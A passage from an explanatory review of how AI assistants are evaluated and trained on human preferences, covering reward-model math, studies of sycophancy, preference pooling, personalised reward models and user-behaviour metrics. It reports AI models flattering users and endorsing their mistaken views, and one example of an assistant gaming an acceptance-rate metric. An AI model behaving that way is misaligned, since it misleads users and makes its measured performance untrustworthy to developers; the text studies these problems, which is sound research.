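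It takes only a mild preference to produce this reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people choose the agreeing answer. The same gap has a larger effect when the developer optimises harder:

| Agreement before training | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify. The first row of the table shows this for light optimisation, but at strength 10 even that model agrees more than half the time. Best-of-N has a similar effect. If the agreeing answer always scores higher, drawing four answers instead of one raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

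A reward model can also give agreement a lower average score than correction even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and people choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is gross flattery, which people choose only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower than that of correction, because the Bradley–Terry model must give gross flattery a very low score to match the 1% rate. Very light optimisation therefore makes agreement slightly rarer. At strength 2, however, training removes the gross flattery but makes mild agreement more common, so agreement overall rises from 30% to 46%. A developer who checked only for gross flattery would conclude that the training had worked.

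The formula also suggests how several harmless-looking changes could have combined in GPT-4o. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, correction leads by 0.2, and training at strength 10 cuts agreement from 30% to 5%. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, agreement leads by 0.1, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training.

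### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The amount is

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) for agreeing answers and m₀ is the average for correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the tenant's case it is ½ × log(2.72/1) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Among all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have given, so it should preserve most of the other benefits of training.

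The penalty does nothing about the 30% present at the start. It also needs software to detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, which is hard when people only hint at their views. If the detector classifies soft agreement as neutral, the policy model can learn to agree softly. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not test it in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N by subtracting a similar agreement signal.

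They tested the mechanism on factual questions to which someone had added a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

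The researchers then ran best-of-N with a different language model. As the theory predicts, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. But the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so optimising against them would often have made the answers more truthful. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may have differed in length or warmth, so some of the gap in scores may reflect style.

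### Agreement in preference data

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people like being flattered and that reward models learn this preference from their choices. To test this, researchers have to separate flattery from deserved agreement. In one case that Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used to check their method, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to wreck the landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. A sycophantic answer sympathises and endorses the plan. A good answer also sympathises, because the anger is justified, but explains that the plan means faking reviews and suggests one honest review and a complaint to the housing authorities.

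The researchers had a language model assess the claims that users made in HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, and then grade how far each answer agreed, on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
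|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Arena, people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, but this preference is often strongest where agreement is warranted. When a user is right about a fact, preferring the answer that confirms it means preferring the correct answer. In all three datasets, the answers people preferred were also less likely than the alternatives to dispute valid claims.

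Moral claims, which include one-sided accounts of a quarrel, are the exception on Arena. When a moral claim was invalid, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment the gap was −2.3 points. That could be chance, since the paper reports on categories with as few as about 100 comparisons, but it is clearly far from Arena's gap.

Voters' preference for agreement also depended on the user's attitude. On Arena, they preferred the answer that agreed more by 21.8 points when a user with a valid claim seemed defensive or wanted validation. When a user invited criticism and was wrong, they preferred the answer that agreed less by 3.5 points.

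Voters' preference for sycophantic answers is even smaller when only inappropriate agreement is counted. In about a fifth of the Arena pairs, one answer agreed inappropriately and the other did not, and voters chose the sycophantic one 55% of the time. The figure was 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. In the remaining pairs, either both answers were sycophantic or neither was, so those votes could not show whether voters preferred sycophancy.

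These results depend on the grader. It matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items, but three language models agreed on only 71–78% of answers when they graded the Arena and HH-RLHF data for inappropriate agreement. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The researchers didn't train a model on any of this data, so they couldn't see how much sycophancy the gaps would produce.

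### Rubrics and personal profiles

Sycophancy can also enter training without human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for judging answers by values such as supportiveness and empathy. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

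The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

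Information about the user had a larger effect. Many assistants remember facts about a user and include them before each new question. To test the effect of this, the researchers wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each designed to tempt a model into endorsing a doubtful claim. In one, a student with three days left to submit a college application has built the essay around a statistic that the evidence doesn't support.

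They gave these messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Agreement increased for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Putting a long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the total increase to 2.4 points.

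Real profiles are usually vaguer than these invented ones, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller. Still, a developer who tests a model without its memory could miss some of its sycophancy. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Advice about real conflicts

Most pairs in a preference dataset contain two answers that are about equally agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, instead gave people advice that clearly took their side or clearly didn't. They first measured how often existing models take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but eleven models sided with the writer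 in 51% of cases on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such advice. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other group's had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

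Afterwards, participants gave ratings on seven-point scales. These are the estimated differences, in points, between people who received sycophantic advice and people who did not:

| | First imagined quarrel study | Second imagined quarrel study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
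| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic advice left people who were discussing their own conflict 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of participants who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

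In the second study, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI system. People rated the advice lower when told it came from an AI system, but it influenced their judgment just as much. The first study varied how warm the reply's tone was, which made no difference to whether people thought they were right.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so people may have rated the agreeable chatbot higher partly because the other one told them that they had behaved unacceptably. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as taking their side. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the agreeable chatbot was sometimes right and the critical one sometimes unfair. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation,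 not whether they later apologised.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

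*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two more sycophantic ones. The objective version had the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. The ordinary assistant had the highest satisfaction rating, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.76 for the objective version. Adding more sycophancy did not increase satisfaction, perhaps because the ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic. Conversation length did not reflect these differences, since all four versions averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges per discussion.

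### When a small preference matters

The experiments and the preference data seem to give different results on how much people like sycophancy, but they mostly cover different situations. Cheng and colleagues chose personal quarrels, where people's own reputations are at stake, and made the two kinds of advice as different as possible. Most prompts in HH-RLHF and Arena involve factual claims, and the two answers often agree with the user to the same extent. Arena voters also strongly preferred agreement on invalid moral claims, the part of the Arena data closest to those quarrels.

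Even a weak preference for inappropriate agreement in the data can lead to much more of it after training. Suppose a reward model learned exactly the 55% preference found on Arena, and the starting model agreed inappropriately 30% of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training at strength 2 would raise that rate to 39%, and at strength 10 to 76%. With a 50% preference, as in Community Alignment, the rate would stay at 30%. A better way of collecting preferences might therefore prevent much of the increase.

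Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent judges would produce less sycophantic reward models, because people who write a prompt and then judge the answers may share the prompt's mistaken belief. The three datasets fit this idea loosely. Arena's visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to prompts they had written, while Community Alignment's annotators also judged answers to prompts the researchers had set. But Community Alignment differed in other ways too, such as its deliberately varied answers, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly. Thumbs ratings are the extreme case, because the rater is always the person whose belief the answer confirmed or corrected.

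Asking people later how satisfied they are, as OpenAI proposed, will help only if they find out that the chatbot's advice was bad. A shopper discovers that a television lacks the promised feature, but someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may keep rating the chatbot highly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to make amends.

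A developer can test for sycophancy directly, using prompts with claims already known to be valid or invalid. The prompts need to include both kinds, or a model could pass by disputing everything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 3,298 messages contain no valid claims, so they can measure whether a model gives in too easily but not whether it is needlessly argumentative.

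## Whose preferences are counted

Suppose 60% of tenants want reassurance and choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.7. The other 40% want every caveat and choose A with probability 0.2. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them gives both answers the same score, as it would if every tenant had chosen at random. Separate reward models for the two groups would score A 0.85 higher for the tenants who want reassurance and B 1.39 higher for those who want caveats.

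The reward model doesn't receive each annotator's identity, so its scores depend on the proportion of annotators in each group. If 80% of the annotators wanted reassurance, A would win 60% of the comparisons and get the higher score, even though no annotator's preferences had changed.

### What pooling does to a minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule, provided there is enough data and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who would choose it over another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

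Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose leaving out the grant makes 80% of users better off by 0.1 each and the other 20% worse off by 5 each. The average user is then 0.92 worse off, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, and RLHF would train the chatbot to do so.

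The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose three annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, X, Z. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and all of those with Z, an average of 80%, while Y averages 70%. If the two who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X's average falls to 60% while Y's stays at 70%, so Y comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the answer. They tested the model on HH-RLHF, mixing comparisons that rewarded helpfulness with comparisons that rewarded harmlessness. The model detected where the two goals conflicted. But a range of scores doesn't show which users would like the answer.

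### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers also decide whose preferences count when they hire annotators. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were probably the easier pairs, since the two experts disagreed about half the time across the whole dataset.

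Yet both groups ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha warns against relying on this agreement. With ten models evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, switching from one group to the other would change the order an estimated 86% of the time, assuming the switch affects each model independently.

Three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. How often a judge agrees with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

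### HUMAINE

The HUMAINE study, which Petrova and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, measured how model rankings differ across the public. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in pairs. Participants answered five questions about each pair, covering task performance, communication, conversational flow, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

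The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Their statistical model gives each language model an overall score, adjusts it for each group of raters, and weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. Suppose a language model's adjustment is +0.3 among people under 35, zero among those aged 35 to 54, and −0.3 among people over 54. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the adjustments cancel out. If 28% of adults are under 35 and 40% are over 54, weighting puts the language model slightly below its unadjusted score.

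Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

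Some of this movement in the rankings is chance. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect the age, political and ethnic groups about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why ranks shifted about twice as much across age groups as across political or ethnic groups.

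Older people also called more comparisons a tie. The share of ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest to 12.5% among the oldest for the overall winner, and from 32% to 39% for task performance. Because 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, HUMAINE shows much less about which models each group trusts than about which ones it prefers.

All three authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard partly by citing its "diverse, representative pool", so the company benefits if developers believe it matters who votes. The researchers have published the data, so others can check the analysis. But census weights can't correct for any differences between a 60-year-old who takes paid online studies and other 60-year-olds.

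### Reward models for one person

A personal reward model scores an answer for a particular user. One common design describes every answer by a few shared features and learns how much weight each user gives them. Suppose answer A has 2 points for reassurance and 0.5 for caution, and answer B has the reverse. One user gives reassurance a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.3, so A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.00, and the model predicts a 68% chance that this user will choose A. Another user gives reassurance a weight of 0.2 and caution 1.0, so A scores 0.9 and B scores 2.1, and the model predicts a 77% chance that this user will choose B. In practice, the model learns the features during training, and they may not match any quality that has a name.

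The main difficulty with personal reward models is the lack of data. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that a population model can pool everyone's judgments, while a personal one has to learn from a single user's limited feedback. Developers therefore usually combine shared weights with a small adjustment for each user.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether the adjustments help. They used Community Alignment and PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated models' answers in 2023. On Community Alignment, setting every personal adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, adjustments learned from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights alone. On both datasets, someone else's weights predicted a person's choices about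 as well as that person's own weights did.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. In a test with invented users who had opposing tastes, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or ones that the underlying reward model represents differently.

An earlier method had seemed much more accurate, at about 98%. Its published code stored rejected answers in a different format from chosen ones, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed which answers had been rejected. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell to about 59%.

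### PRISM-X

Predicting a person's past choices is different from giving them answers they like. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in September 2025 to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was the original Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned a second copy on everyone's PRISM choices with DPO, and a third with a method that also learned a short code for each person's tastes. The fourth was an untuned Llama with a description of the person in its prompt.

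| Version | Favourite opening answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the person | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People preferred both tuned models to the original, but about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from tuning on everyone's choices, and personal tuning added only 1.5 points. Participants may have asked about the same kinds of topics as in 2023, so the shared model could already have learned what suited them. The description in the prompt did badly largely because it led to shorter answers. Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the leading assistants use such descriptions.

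Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers measured the increases by comparing both tuned models with the untuned ones, so the increases aren't specific to personal tuning.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics and how they had described their values and how an AI should behave. The simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated with real people's at 0.98 to 0.99, but they were much worse at predicting which model an individual liked best. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, compared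 with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would have trouble matching every choice.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last as the best 7.2% of the time. It also tended to choose safe subjects such as work–life balance, while real people brought up abortion and immigration. GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared, and better simulators exist.

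Simulators can also rely too heavily on a person's group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated people. A developer who used simulated users to compare groups could therefore greatly overestimate the differences between them.

### What an outside judge lacks

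*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the person asking wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. Without the list, the best evaluator, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that covered it 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the list, it did so 98% to 99% of the time, which suggests that most of its errors came from not knowing what the person wanted.

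Most evaluators in the test had no information about the user. They still beat random guessing, partly because some personal criteria are things that almost anyone would want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Annotators rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the evaluators less accurate. Having another model first turn those questions into a list of likely criteria worked better.

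The people who asked the questions didn't judge the answers. The benchmark also predicted later performance only weakly. Its ranking of six reward models correlated with their results at 0.26 in best-of-16 and 0.37 in PPO, though earlier personal benchmarks did worse.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), the users themselves were the judges. The researchers asked 87 people for questions from their own ChatGPT history, along with facts and preferences that an assistant might remember about them. For each question, the same language model wrote one answer with nine of these memories and one without. The researchers then selected pairs in which the memories had made a substantial difference.

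With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. When the instructions told the model to use memories wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers then tested how well automatic evaluators could predict the 291 choices in which people had a clear preference:

| Method of prediction | Correct |
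|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| Skywork reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% |
| Skywork reward model, not shown the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge, shown the memories | 58.1% |
| Model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% |

With so few choices, each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so neither GPT-5.2 nor the Skywork model was clearly better than always predicting the more common choice. Both models overvalued personal details. Skywork favoured the answer with memories 81.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 67.2%, compared with 45.0% for the users.

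An outside judge can see that a memory is relevant but not whether the user wants to hear about it. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about a deposit, and the assistant remembers that the tenant lost a job last year. The tenant could find it useful if the assistant mentioned free legal help, or could find it intrusive. The judge also doesn't know what the tenant has already tried or how much the tenant knows about the law.

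The best predictor in the table was trained and tested on different people, so it had learned shared tastes in how assistants use memories. It gave the most weight to headings and length, followed by how relevant the memories were. Its lead is smaller than it looks. People tended to prefer Gemini's answers without memories and Claude's with them, so always predicting the more common choice for each language model would have been right about 64% of the time. When ten users repeated some comparisons three days later, they kept only 73.9% of their clear preferences.

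### Averaging, reporting by group or personalising

Evaluators have to decide how to handle disagreement among raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that the trained model's behaviour depends on who gives the ratings and how the developer combines them.

Averaging is the natural choice for a developer who will release the same model to everyone. It uses every judgment, and the results from PRISM and Community Alignment suggest that most of what current methods can predict about people's choices is shared. It can also protect privacy, because working with overall proportions avoids storing individual preferences, as *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) points out. But averaging disadvantages people with unusual needs, like the students who needed the grant.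 *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent social groups. Census weights make each group's share of the vote match its share of the population, but a small group can still be outvoted every time.

A company whose customers are mostly retired could learn from results reported by group that Magistral Medium may suit them less well than its overall rank suggests. But estimating scores for ten separate groups as precisely as one overall score takes ten times as many judgments, and participants have to reveal their age, ethnicity or politics. Group averages can also hide disagreement, as the overall average does. Tenants who want reassurance may be of any age, so splitting the votes by age wouldn't reveal them. Developers can look for other divisions later only if they keep each person's judgments separate. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a dataset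 for training reward models, because it contains only combined ratings.

Personalising is the only one of these options that could give answer A to one tenant and B to another. When describing their ideal AI, 49.8% of PRISM-X participants asked for personalised guidance, up from 42.2% two years earlier. For acceptability, participants gave 74.2 out of 100 to methods that use their stated preferences or ratings, and 52.5 to methods that infer their tastes from sources such as chat history or demographics. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds that predicting someone will like a personalised answer is not the same as having their consent to collect or keep the information behind it.

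Giving a model a profile of the user is enough to make it more sycophantic, and a reward model trained on one user's preferences may also learn what that user likes to hear, such as that the landlord is always in the wrong in a dispute. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using personal preferences only for matters of taste, such as length, tone and level of detail, and checking legal claims the same way for every user.

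## Measures taken from users in real use

People who use an assistant for their own purposes know what they wanted from it, while an outside judge has to guess. Companies therefore ask users for ratings and record what they do, such as repeating a question, copying an answer or coming back the following week. Both kinds of measure are easy to misread. For example, if a tenant asks about a deposit, reads the answer and closes the window, the company can't tell whether the tenant left to write to the landlord or gave up.

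### Ratings and buttons

A satisfaction rating is usually a number from 1 to 5 that people give at the end of a conversation. Companies report the average, or the share of people who gave a 4 or 5. Ratings can be used for long conversations, which are hard to compare fairly between models. But people usually give a rating before they know whether the advice worked, and people who leave early don't give one.

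For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ratings from people in the United States who each talked to one of seven AI models through a voice assistant for ten minutes. The models' average scores on 40 standard tasks correlated with the ratings at 0.85. Choosing a small set of test questions and weighting them to fit the ratings raised this to 0.98. Both figures are rough because there were only seven models, and the true value of the first could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. People complained of long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the standard tests did not emphasise.

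Ratings of products that people chose for themselves are harder to compare. In a March 2026 survey of 388 active users of seven chat services, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek received statistically indistinguishable satisfaction ratings. The three may still differ in quality, because people who disliked a service had probably stopped using it, and those who stayed wanted different things. People chose ChatGPT for its interface and Claude for the quality of its answers, while many DeepSeek users came to it through word of mouth.

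Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect far more ratings than surveys, but only from people who choose to click. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and half are pleased with it. If 5% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 1% of the displeased users click thumbs-down, there will be 250 positive clicks and 50 negative ones. That makes 83% of the clicks positive, although only half the users are pleased.

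The company can still compare two versions of the assistant if people click at the same rates for both. A version that pleased 60% of users would get 88% positive clicks, so the better version would still score higher. But if a new version pleased half of users, as before, and its mistakes were so irritating that 2% of the displeased now clicked, positive clicks would fall to 71%. If the displeased left without clicking, the figure would rise towards 100%.

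Asking a random sample of users is more reliable, though some won't reply. If a company asks 1,000 people and 450 of the 600 who reply are pleased, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The range is this wide because 400 people didn't reply, so following up with them can be more useful than asking another 1,000 people.

### What people do next

Companies can also use behaviour, which they can record for everyone. The usual measures are simple rates:

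| Measure | How a company calculates it | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | Share of requests that the user soon asks again in other words | The tenant liked the first answer and wants more detail |
| Accepted or copied output | Share of suggestions that people accept, or answers they copy | Someone copies an answer to ask a friend whether it is true |
| Abandoned tasks | Share of tasks that people leave unfinished | The tenant got what they needed and left |
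| Return visits | Share of new users who come back within, say, 30 days | An employer requires people to use the product |

Software that counts repeated requests has to detect when two messages mean the same thing. If a tenant asks "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" and then writes "No, I mean he won't reply at all", the assistant probably misunderstood the first message. A tenant who believes a confident but false answer has no reason to ask again, so the most damaging errors may not raise the rate of repeated requests.

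Acceptance rates depend on how often an assistant makes suggestions. A coding assistant that makes 100 suggestions and has 30 accepted scores 30%. If it makes only the 40 safest suggestions and has 20 accepted, it scores 50%, but the programmer gets ten fewer useful suggestions. Counting how much accepted code remains a month later is more informative, because programmers often accept a suggestion and then delete or rewrite it.

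Abandonment is ambiguous because a user may leave after getting what they needed or after giving up. Search engines have the same problem when the results page answers the question and nobody clicks on a link. A company can ask some of the people who left whether they got what they needed, or look for signs that they didn't, such as asking the same question again the next day.

Return visits, often called retention, show that people had a reason to come back. But a tenant who uses an assistant to recover a deposit may never need it again, while someone whose problem was solved badly may return every day. In the March 2026 survey, over 80% of people used two or more services and could switch easily. A return visit may therefore mean someone prefers the service, or only that they use it for one kind of task and a competitor for the rest.

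### Satisfaction inferred from conversations

Users often indicate in their next message, without being asked, whether a response satisfied them, for example by writing "Perfect, thanks" or "that isn't what I asked". SPUR, a method that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to look for such signs in three steps. The model first reads conversations labelled as satisfying or unsatisfying and explains how the user's messages support each label. It then condenses the explanations into a rubric, and finally scores new conversations against it.

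People can read the rubric and find mistakes in it. But if the labels come from thumbs ratings, the rubric describes how users who leave ratings express themselves. A polite user who writes "thanks anyway" after a useless answer could easily be classed as satisfied.

A complaint can also tell a developer what the user wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether a model could learn from such replies in logs of real conversations. Using the content of the feedback improved the model's answers to short test questions, but not to longer, more complex ones. These replies are therefore more reliable for finding out why users are unhappy than as training data.

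### What people are trying to do

An average satisfaction score can change when people start using an assistant for different tasks. Suppose 90% of people are satisfied with its translations and 60% with its advice. If advice grows from 20% to 50% of use and translation makes up the rest, overall satisfaction falls from 84% to 75%, even though the assistant is no worse at either task.

*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2024) sorts uses by purpose so that satisfaction can be measured separately for each. Three annotators read 50 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and used them to revise categories developed for Microsoft's Bing Chat. The revised list has seven purposes: finding information, solving specialised problems, working with text, getting advice, seeking creative ideas, leisure, and use through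 software.

The researchers surveyed 411 people, who most often used language models to work with text, find information and solve specialised problems. About 40% had asked for advice or creative ideas. The survey asked how satisfied people were with each use and whether they wanted detailed or concise answers, factual or creative ones, and professional knowledge or common sense. The survey spread mainly through the social media accounts of graduate students and professors, so the percentages probably don't apply to the wider public. The questions could still be useful to a company with quite different users.

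In "vibe-testing", people try a model on tasks from their own lives and judge the results by whatever matters to them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical. It found that 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had used one that felt very different from what they would expect given its benchmark scores. The most common criteria were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted into their work (41%).

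The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They found that people adapt both the questions they ask and the standards they use to judge the answers. To automate this, they had a language model turn a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile, then rewrite standard coding problems to suit that person. An LLM judge compared two models' answers from the person's point of view, while ordinary software tests checked whether the code worked.

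These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model:

| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Reworded, but not for the user | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the standards given to the judge. Rewriting the prompts reversed the result for the beginner, possibly because the new prompts gave GPT-5.1 evidence that the user was a beginner. Ordinary rewording made little difference.

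LLMs judged these comparisons in place of users, and GPT-5.1 was both one of the judges and one of the models that rewrote the prompts. The results show how much a ranking depends on the assumed user, but they don't show that real beginners would prefer GPT-5.1. A company could test this by giving the two sets of answers to some beginners among its own users.

### Arena's rankings of agents

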